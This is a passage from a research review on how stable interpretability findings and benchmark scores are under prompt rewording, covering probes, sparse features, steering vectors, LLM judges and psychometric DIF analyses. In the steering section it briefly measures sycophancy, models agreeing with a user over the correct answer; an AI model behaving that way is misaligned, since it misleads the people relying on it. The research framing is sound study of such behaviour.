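*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal online note, describes a sparse feature that seemed important for the whole IOI task. Removing it had the expected average effect across the dataset. But its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA sentences, where the giver's name comes first. Averaging over both name orders had hidden this, as an average edge score can.

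For this feature, configural invariance fails between two wordings that differ only in the order of two names. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits depend mainly on name order. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends reporting an effect's variance along with its average, and checking how much of that variance a suspected factor explains. It also warns that trying many factors until one fits would amount to p-hacking. Testing name order and template avoids this problem if the researcher specifies both before running the experiment.

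A feature can also recur on nearly every prompt because the prompts have similar wording. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and traced which sparse features raise each probe's reading on a given prompt. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce the output of the model's MLPs. For each concept, they graphed these influences for 100 prompts. The graphs varied considerably, but the features that best predicted the probe's reading appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues regard these features as a stable core that the model uses to represent the concept.

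A random feature is a weak baseline, because most sparse features are inactive on most prompts. The selection also favours features that recur, since a feature active on only two of 100 prompts can't predict much about the other 98. A stricter comparison would use features that are active as often as the selected ones but unrelated to the concept.

Some features that Palit and colleagues describe may also track a prompt's wording or topic rather than the concept being studied. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it responded almost identically to positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the kind of text. One reasoning feature appeared for 71 prompts that require reasoning and for none that require only recall, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are a way of phrasing a question. An important truthfulness feature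 responds to place names, which are common in the false statements of the truthfulness dataset.

These features would count as stable across prompts as long as the prompts came from the same datasets. One could test whether the reasoning feature responds to reasoning by asking the comparison questions without "or" and the recall questions with it. If the feature activates on whichever questions contain "or", it responds to the wording.

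When Palit and colleagues removed the features that influenced the toxicity probe but not the next word, the average toxicity score in Gemma-2-2B fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word never changed. Removing the features that influenced only the next word changed that word every time and left the average score at 101.8. A probe can therefore depend on features that don't affect the model's next word, which is another reason rewording might break a probe without changing the answer.

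### Steering vectors from different contrast texts

Researchers usually derive a steering vector by comparing activations on two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The second set determines which differences count as the behaviour, just as the corrupted input does in patching.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors from sparse features at several layers. It links two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are at least slightly similar. It then keeps the 30 links most characteristic of the target prompts compared with the contrast prompts. Each layer's steering vector is the average direction of the features that these links connect in that layer.

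In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the target prompts were kept and the contrast prompts were replaced. In another condition, both sets were redrawn at random. The table compares the results with the original links and vectors. "Reduction" is how much steering lowered the average toxicity score, or the probability of the answer that agrees with the user.

| Contrast texts | Toxicity: shared links (Jaccard) | Cosine | Reduction | Sycophancy: shared links (Jaccard) | Cosine | Reduction |
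|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New texts of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Web pages | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

For toxicity, ordinary web pages led to almost entirely different links, but the vectors still pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.60. This is far above chance, since two random vectors in this model would have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that averaging many features makes the vector insensitive to which links the search selects. The vector from web pages seemed to work less well, but the drop from 0.167 to 0.118 could be chance, given 50 test prompts and effects that vary by about 0.20 from prompt to prompt.

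For sycophancy, comparing the prompts with Wikipedia articles and web pages gave vectors that had no useful effect. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format, because their sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and comparing them with running text mostly picks out features of that format.

That explanation doesn't account for the result with new texts of the same kind, which presumably had the right format. They reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, a fifth of the original effect and below Saadatinia and colleagues' 0.02 minimum for counting an effect. Redrawing both sets at random preserved the effect. So the sycophancy vector depends on more than the format of the contrast prompts, though the experiment doesn't show what else matters.

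The sycophancy results also show that shared links poorly predict a vector's effect. The vectors from the new texts and the redrawn sets had almost the same overlap with the original (0.20 and 0.22), but the first had lost most of its effect and the second had lost none. Their cosines with the original, 0.45 and 0.77, predicted this difference better. But a cosine far above chance does not guarantee an effect, since vectors at 0.33 and 0.35 had none.

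All these changes replaced the original texts with different ones. Paraphrasing the contrast prompts would be a milder test, and toxicity steering would probably pass it. We can't assume the same for sycophancy steering, because its vector changed so much between two sets of similar prompts.

A steering vector can also have different effects on different prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example with statements about gun rights. The average response rose smoothly as the steering became stronger, but the response fell for a substantial share of the prompts. The averages can't show whether those prompts had a wording in common, but if they did, the vector's loading would have the wrong sign in that wording and configural invariance would fail.

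### Which level of invariance fails

In steering, the loading is the change in behaviour per unit of the steering vector, and the intercept is the model's behaviour without steering. Saadatinia and colleagues report the difference between steered and unsteered behaviour, which cancels any change in the intercept and leaves only the loading.

| Finding | What changed | Level that seems to fail | Main doubt |
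|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probes | Style of writing | Metric, and scalar to a lesser extent | Each style has its own best layer |
| Truth probes trained anew on altered text | Typos, word order, language | Metric or strict | New probes can't reveal a change of direction |
| Probe for malicious requests | Typos | Metric or strict | Weaker response and wider scatter look alike |
| Sparse feature for IOI | Name order | Configural | A single feature |
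| Toxicity steering | Contrast texts | Configural for the features, but not clearly for the vector | The texts differ in content too |
| Sycophancy steering | Contrast texts | Configural | The texts differ in content too |

Individual sparse features are less stable than directions that average over many of them, much as a circuit's edges are less stable than its components. This is partly because, if a model represents a concept with several similar features, a search can select one in place of another while the average barely changes. The direction can therefore be stable even when the list of features isn't, so researchers who publish such a list should also publish the direction.

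None of the probe studies that looked at thresholds found a failure that a new threshold alone could fix, which would be the easiest kind to repair. Choosing a new threshold recovered a little of the performance Mishra and colleagues' probes had lost, but did not restore that of David and colleagues' probe. Training on several wordings helped more. A probe trained on all four medical styles gained 0.061 on average in the three non-textbook styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook prose. For David and colleagues' probe, training on messages with typos cut the loss from 12 points to 3.7.

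## How much models' answers change when a question is reworded

When rewording a task changes a circuit, the interpretation depends on whether the model's answers change too. Interpreting a finding about circuits or probes therefore requires knowing how stable the answers are. Studies test this by changing either the wording of the question itself or the instruction and layout around it.

### Early measurements

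In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts: the capitalization of field labels, the separators, the spacing and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best format and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

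The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another.

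The T0pp example is extreme. Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two instructions whose rankings of the models agreed least, out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs for a typical task of this kind, and they tested each instruction on only 100 questions, so chance probably contributed. A better summary is Kendall's W, which is 1 if every instruction ranks the models identically. With this many instructions, W almost equals the average rank correlation between pairs of instructions. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 difficult reasoning tasks, but only from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter.

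### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on many of their tasks, and Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they required a reply to begin with the expected answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of scoring rather than from the models.

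The test uses the same models and templates but scores the answers in two ways. If a model really gives different answers under different templates, its accuracy should vary under any reasonable scoring method. But if rigid scoring causes the variation, a more flexible method should remove it.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each type of task, and scored the replies with a rigid method and a flexible one. On multiple-choice questions, the rigid method takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. On questions about stories, it counts the words the reply shares with the reference answer, so "fifty years" gets only partial credit if the reference is "50 years". The flexible method gives the question, the reference answer and the reply to a second language model, which judges whether the two answers match.

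On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates for Google's Gemma-2 was 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the judge. It also fell for an older model, Llama-2-7B, from 0.14 to 0.02. Model rankings also became more stable. The last column below comes from human graders, who marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

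| Benchmark | Rank correlation between templates, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

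MATH is a useful control. Its scoring program already recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and there the judge made no difference.

The evidence is convincing for average accuracy but not for individual answers. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, even when humans graded the answers. The averages stay almost constant because the gains and losses cancel. Hua and colleagues also didn't reword the questions themselves, so their result applies only to changes in instructions and layout.

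On multiple-choice questions, the two methods differ in timing as well as strictness. The rigid one uses probabilities from before the model has written anything, while the judge assesses the finished reply. One of the templates requires an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to its eventual choice.

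Circuit studies have the same weakness, because they usually compare the logits of two tokens at the last position. If a new wording makes the model begin its reply differently, the logit difference can shrink even though the model would go on to give the same answer. In a circuit search, this change in the reply's phrasing would look like a change in how well the model does the task. Researchers can check for this by letting the model finish its reply under each wording.

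A judge can also be sensitive to wording, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed the preferred response on two of ten questions for one judge and three of ten for another. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that the structure of the judging prompt could shift scores by more than 5 points, while the randomness setting shifted them by at most 0.6. The effect of prompt structure did not carry over consistently to a second pairing of judge and model. This sensitivity matters less for Hua and colleagues' results, because their judge had fixed instructions and a reference answer and agreed closely with the human graders (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

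### Reworded benchmark questions

Rewording the questions themselves also leaves averages fairly stable but changes many individual answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) generated five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of questions. Most models scored lower on paraphrases than on the original questions, but the ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) above 0.9 on every benchmark. The ranking was easy to preserve because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and models of nearly equal quality would change places more often.

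In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 13 models answer in their own words. Average accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less when questions were reworded. To measure instability, they compared the result for the original question with the most common result across its versions. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the two differed on 23% of questions, yet using the most common result gave exactly the same accuracy as the original wording.

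The six Qwen3 models differ mainly in size, so they provide the cleanest test of whether more capable models give more stable answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the original result differed from the majority.

| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 |
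| 1.7 billion | 11.4 | 11.9 | 23.1 | 21.8 |
| 4 billion | 5.7 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 20.3 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| 32 billion | 4.1 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Instability falls sharply with model size on mathematics questions, less sharply on questions about misconceptions, and not consistently on questions about obscure facts. The smallest model looks stable on SimpleQA only because it almost always declines to answer. Even the largest model gets only 4% of those questions right, and much of its instability probably comes from switching between a wrong answer and no answer. Models seem to be least stable on questions they can't reliably answer, which would also explain why human graders found so many changes on GPQA.

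Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, include two commercial models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of alteration. These are the averages over the six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Typos and other damage to words | Paraphrase |
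|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's accuracy more than paraphrasing did, but the typos were severe: by default, each word had a 50% chance of containing one. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on average accuracy except in GPT-5. GPT-5's drop is unlikely to come from a lack of capability, because much weaker models lost less accuracy. A scoring problem might explain some of the drop, since GPT-5 had to reply with only the letter of an option, and having a judge grade its answers could test this.

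*Brittlebench* found that a single alteration to the prompt changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this is less alarming than it sounds because even a swap between neighbours counts as a change. The mildest alterations gave rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, which correspond to about two such swaps. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines had a larger effect, with correlations as low as 0.63.

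Romanou and colleagues also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the alterations. They split the variance in correctness into a part between questions and a part within them:

Var(Y) = Var(average result per question) + average of Var(results within a question)

The score Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model always gets 96 of 100 questions right and gets the other four right under half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and the variance within questions, which comes from wording, is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 51% of the total. Wording can therefore account for half the variance in a model's scores even when it affects whether the model is right on only 4% of questions. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, their figure for wording also includes any randomness in the model's replies.

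### Do stronger models lose more?

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The Wording Effect*, concluding that sensitivity to wording does not fade as models improve, because strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain. They generated about 20 rewordings of each question. A model's worst-case score counts only the questions it answers correctly in every version, while its best-case score counts those it answers correctly in at least one. The gap between the two scores averaged 74.7 points over eight open models and three benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% on the original GSM8K problems, but 38.0% in the worst case and 99.0% in the best.

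Part of this result is arithmetic. If R is the accuracy on the original wording, W the worst case and B the best, then

loss − gain = (R − W) − (B − R) = 2R − W − B

A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points but lose up to 95, so the difference will tend to rise with R whatever the model does. The worst-case measure also becomes stricter with each added rewording. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 20 versions right only 36% of the time.

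The rates for single rewordings are easier to interpret, and they are still high. Adding whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Thakur and colleagues print an example of the second rewording, in which Microsoft's Phi-4's answer is that there is too little information to work out the total thickness of four books. The printed part of the reworded problem contains none of the measurements, so this answer was correct if the full version omits them too.

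There are other reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Some of the transformations, such as "content removal" and "added ambiguity", sound as though they could change the problem itself, and no person checked the results. Qwen3-8B also scored only 48% on the original GSM8K problems, while Faghih and colleagues measured 93% for the same model. The two groups used different samples of problems, but a gap this large suggests that something in the setup, such as a limit on the length of replies, caused failures unrelated to wording.

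On balance, more capable models seem to change their answers less when a question with a definite answer is reworded. Lunardi and colleagues also found that among models above 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.79). This may not hold for other tasks. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored how well a robot had carried out an instruction, and the larger models in a family tended to be more sensitive to how the instruction was worded. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1 more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent. No broad study of rewording seems to cover the stronger models released later in 2026.

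### Checking that a paraphrase asks the same thing

A faulty paraphrase makes a stable model look unstable. Suppose a model is 90% accurate however a question is worded, but a tenth of the paraphrases accidentally change the question's meaning. If the model's replies to those never match the original answer, its measured accuracy falls to 81%. This 9-point drop is larger than most of the paraphrasing effects described above.

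A failure rate of one in ten is realistic for generated instructions. An annotator read all the instructions that GPT-3.5 had generated for Mizrahi and colleagues and judged 10% wrong for the simple word tasks and 16% wrong for the difficult reasoning tasks. The rate depended on how the instructions were generated and reached 21% for one method on the word tasks. Annotators also don't always agree on which instructions are wrong. On the reasoning tasks, agreement between the first annotator and a second had a kappa of only 0.49.

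Most newer studies rely on language models to filter the paraphrases, with human raters checking a sample at best:

| Study | How it checks meaning | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | One model judges whether both versions ask the same thing, and a second checks that each implies the other | Raters agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs |
| Romanou and colleagues | The expected answer must stay the same, with no necessary information lost | Three experts labelled samples of the riskiest word changes |
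| Thakur and colleagues | A model judges whether a new reader would reach the same answer | None |
| Lunardi and colleagues | The prompt for generating paraphrases asks for the same meaning | Left to future work |

Faghih and colleagues' data suggest that even a careful filter lets through enough faulty paraphrases to affect results. On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average across versions, whether they started at 63% or 95%. Under majority voting, 11 of the 13 regained roughly two thirds or more of that loss. This is broadly what we would expect if a small share of the paraphrases were faulty or unusually hard, because a few bad versions lower the average but rarely change the majority. GSM8K also had the lowest agreement between the filter and human raters, at 92.4%.

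With only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, the share of GSM8K questions on which the original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The share hardly changed for weak models. Poor paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the remaining instability in these two strong models, although few questions are involved.

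Strict paraphrase filters can also make models look more stable than they are by rejecting unusual but legitimate wordings. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two threatened things a model would protect first, and discards a paraphrase if either of two judge models rejects it on any criterion. On the 262 prompts with an accepted paraphrase, four models' choices showed no statistically reliable change. The paper rightly limits this conclusion to the paraphrases that passed.

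None of these checks covers difficulty. Two questions can have the same meaning and answer, but one may be harder to read because it uses rarer words or a more tangled sentence. Thakur and colleagues found that models largely agree on which transformations do the most harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. They take this to mean that fragility depends on the rewording rather than the model, but it could equally mean that some rewordings make the problem harder for anyone. Comparing people's accuracy on both versions would help settle this. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and treats a fully rephrased judging prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests.

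A study also needs a baseline for how much answers change for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) suggests sampling repeatedly from the unchanged prompt, which is the behavioural counterpart of the resampling baseline for circuits. Repeating the prompt produces no variation in models that always choose the most probable token, so a trivial edit could provide the baseline instead. By that standard, Thakur and colleagues should compare the 48.9% of correct answers lost to their most harmful rewording with the 11.7% lost to extra whitespace, not with zero.

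### Stable answers and stable mechanisms

Once the paraphrases are sound and the scoring is fair, there are four possible combinations of behaviour and mechanism:

| | Mechanism stays the same | Mechanism changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers stay the same** | The mechanism probably does the task in all the wordings tested | The model has several routes to the answer, or the search chose different parts of one redundant mechanism |
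| **Answers change** | The cause lies outside the part described, or a signal within it has become weaker | The new wording engages a different and less successful computation, or the model has taken it as a different task |

Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two name orders in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, even on prompts it answers correctly. Testing only the answers would not reveal this difference, but a probe or steering vector built on one of the circuits might fail under the other name order.

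In the lower left cell, the circuit for finding the recipient could work normally while an earlier step processes the sentence incorrectly or a later step puts the result in the wrong format. The circuit would still correctly describe its part of the task, but it would not explain why the model fails. To find the fault, a researcher could copy activations, one layer at a time, from a wording the model answers correctly into one it gets wrong, and note which layers restore the right answer.

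The lower right cell is the hardest to interpret. A different circuit on the failed prompts may cause the failure, or it may be an artefact, because faithfulness is unreliable when the model responds weakly. The same experiment helps distinguish the two. If restoring the original mechanism's activations also restores the answer, the change of mechanism probably contributed to the failure.

Researchers have to assign each question to a cell separately, because average accuracy can stay the same while a fifth of the individual answers change. When a circuit study reports equal accuracy under two wordings, its results may average over all four cells. No one appears to have sorted a large set of checked paraphrases this way. Sclar and colleagues come close by showing that accuracy tended to vary more across formats when the formats were easier to distinguish using the model's internal representation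 of the prompt. This correlation links internal differences to behavioural differences across tasks, but it doesn't show which internal differences change an answer.

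## Psychometric analyses of models' answers

A model's average accuracy can stay the same when questions are reworded, even if many of its answers change. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) can identify which questions become harder or easier by more than the test as a whole. Researchers have begun to run these tests on language models' answers, but no one appears to have applied them to circuits or probes.

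### Language models as test takers

Item response theory is the usual psychometric model for questions scored as right or wrong. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that test taker i answers item j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. For a benchmark, each language model is a test taker and each question is an item.

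The equation means that the log odds of a right answer are θ − b, measured in logits. (The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens are also called logits but are a different quantity.) Making a question one logit easier multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.72, which raises a 50% chance to 73%, or a 90% chance to 96%.

A second version multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. Discrimination corresponds to a loading in the factor model, and difficulty corresponds roughly to an intercept. A third version adds a minimum chance of success for items that test takers can guess.

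### An additive model of prompts and questions

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, use the Rasch model to estimate how accuracy varies over many templates without running every question in every template. Their method, PromptEval, analyses one language model at a time and puts the templates in the place of the test takers:

log odds of a right answer = θ_i − β_j

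Here θ_i is how well the model does with template i, and β_j is the difficulty of question j. Some versions predict θ_i from the template's text, but every version only adds a prompt term to a question term.

An additive model allows one wording to be harder than another overall. If template B is one logit harder than template A, it lowers the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. The model leaves out interactions, in which a wording makes some questions harder and others easier. Including them would require a further term δ_ij for each pair of template and question, which a DIF analysis measures.

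In this invented example, the percentages are a model's chances of answering correctly:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Question 2 | 60% | 80% |

Both templates and both questions average 70%, so the additive model predicts 70% in every cell. This matches each template's average but not the probability in any individual cell. Changing the template shifts the two questions by 0.98 logits each, in opposite directions.

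PromptEval can ignore this because it estimates averages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, it accurately estimated how accuracy was distributed over 100 templates, using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. However, the proof that its estimates converge on the true values assumes that the additive model is correct.

The same data show signs of interaction between template and question. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models with all 100 templates. Averaged over subjects, the choice of template made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, scores with the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. The ranking of templates also varied between subjects. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between these rankings, was at most 0.45 for any model, whereas it would be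 near 1 if each template affected all questions equally.

Chance accounts for some of this disagreement. The gap between the best and worst of 100 random values is about five standard deviations, so a gap of 10 points implies a standard deviation of only 2. With about 250 questions per subject, random changes in individual answers could produce much of that variation.

In a smaller experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge model 100 different prompts for scoring the replies of four language models. Some prompts led to higher scores for all four, which an additive model can describe. The ranking of the four also changed under 36% of the prompts. An additive model can't describe that change, but the four were similar enough in quality that noise could have reordered them.

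### Prompt configurations as groups

A 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, comes closest to formally testing for invariance across wordings. It treats each prompt configuration, such as a particular order and format of the answer options, as a group in the psychometric sense.

The first half of the dissertation covers tests given to many groups of people, such as surveys in dozens of countries. Most DIF methods compare only a few groups. One alternative is to estimate the differences between groups on all items together, with a penalty that sets weakly supported differences to zero. The standard penalty, the lasso, treats each difference separately. The dissertation's version, the group exponential lasso, links differences on the same item, so evidence of DIF in one country affects how the method treats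 that item in others. In simulations, it found small DIF effects that the lasso missed.

The second half introduces PrismEval, which extends the analysis to language models. PrismEval divides the variation in performance into the main effect of each prompt variable and a random effect for each item, which captures the remaining, more complicated interactions. PromptEval leaves out this random effect.

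The dissertation analyses the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations from *DOVE*, a public dataset by Habba, Arviv and colleagues. *DOVE* jointly varies separators, option labels, instruction wording and other features, with thousands of variants per question. The dissertation reports that scores depend strongly on the prompt and that some models are systematically more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks showed task-specific shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

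If that last result is right, most of the effect of prompt format is common to many tasks, and an additive model is a reasonable approximation. But methods of this kind shrink small effects towards zero, so small interactions may be more common than they appear. The result also covers only changes to options and instructions, and rewording the question itself may interact more with its content.

Five models are also very few test takers for a DIF analysis, so PrismEval has to pool information across configurations, such as all those with the same option labels. This should give good estimates of the average effect of each formatting choice, but it can't show whether the same tasks would shift in another model.

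The dissertation also points out that a prompt configuration can change a task's difficulty and a model's capability at the same time. The two effects can't be separated from the answers alone, which is the anchor problem again.

PrismEval does not seem to have its own paper yet. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a related design, in which a judge model rates the same texts under an original prompt, a version with a typo, a version with an extra line break, and a paraphrase. Each text has a single latent quality, while each prompt has its own discrimination and its own thresholds between ratings. If the paraphrase has higher thresholds, the judge is stricter under it, which corresponds to a failure of scalar invariance. If it has lower discrimination, the judge separates good texts from bad ones less sharply, which corresponds to a failure of metric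 invariance. The method could therefore test both kinds of invariance across wordings, but it has no term for a prompt that raises the judge's rating of one text relative to another of equal quality.

The same psychometric vocabulary refers to different things in these studies:

| Study | Test taker | Item | What varies in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Template | Question | The template |
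| *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* | Language model | Task | The configuration, as a group |
| *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* | Text to be judged | Judging prompt | The judging prompt |

Two other DIF studies of language models group the test takers instead of the prompts, so neither is about wording. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compare people with chatbots. *LLMs as Math Examinees* describes a plan to give an international school mathematics test to 300 models.

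### Questions translated into other languages

The largest study of differential item functioning (DIF) that puts the same questions in different words is *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026). They tested 102 models on the MGSM benchmark (250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models were instruction-trained open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

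They estimated the difficulty of every question separately in each language. The quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages served as anchor items to put these estimates on the same scale as the English ones. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. The mean shift in difficulty, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 logits. For MMLU, 31.8% of the tested questions showed DIF and the mean shift was 1.50 logits. A shift of 1.14 logits changes a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%, and a shift of 1.50 changes it to 82% or 18%. By comparison, the ETS threshold for large DIF in school tests is about 0.64 logits.

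Several features of the analysis make the figures look larger than the underlying effect:

- The anchors are the most stable questions, so the tested ones are the less stable three quarters. If none of the anchors has DIF, the share for all of MGSM is about 36%.
- Estimation error always adds to an average of absolute values. With 102 models, it would produce a mean shift of at least 0.2 logits even if no question had DIF.
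- Swahili raises the MMLU average a great deal. It had DIF in 69% of questions, while the other five languages had between 21% and 27%.

Estimation error may also explain why MMLU has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer significant ones. The models' results on most MMLU questions were highly predictable, which suggests that nearly all models got them right or nearly all got them wrong. The difficulty of such questions is hard to estimate precisely.

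Discrimination was much less stable than difficulty. As a resampling baseline, Dhar and colleagues split the models in half and estimated the discrimination of the MGSM questions from each half in the same language. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.61, but between languages the correlation was only 0.10. Metric invariance therefore seems to fail too, though Dhar and colleagues did not test individual questions for it because they had no stable anchors for discrimination. Their DIF test assumes that all questions discriminate equally, so some of the apparent shifts in difficulty may be differences in discrimination.

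These percentages are a poor estimate of what paraphrasing would do. Translation replaces almost every token, while a paraphrase in the same language often keeps the names, numbers and technical terms. Models have also seen far less text in Swahili or Telugu than in English, so they may not understand a question that they could solve in English. Translators can also introduce errors or unfamiliar terms. The assumption that a model has the same ability in both versions is more reasonable for two English wordings, and it would reduce the dependence on anchors.

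### Questionnaires written for people

Another group of studies tests whether language models' scores on psychological questionnaires mean the same thing as people's scores. These studies compare models with people, but two of their findings are also relevant to wording.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* used a 50-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits. Such inventories include reversed items, so agreeing with "I am extraverted" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am introverted" lowers it. The models often agreed with both. Their answers did not reproduce the five factors found in human answers, so even configural invariance failed.

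*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes similar results for three models on another Big Five inventory. The tendency to agree shifted answers by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. The factor model's fit was far below acceptable levels even where Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether answers to different items are consistent, was high.

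A model's average score can hide the fact that it gives the same answer to every item. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that human averages on a five-point scale are often near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A model that answers 4 to every item scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within that human range.

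Changing the surface of a questionnaire has uneven effects. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability across variations of items and prompts. An earlier version by Jung and colleagues, with 13 models, gives the details:

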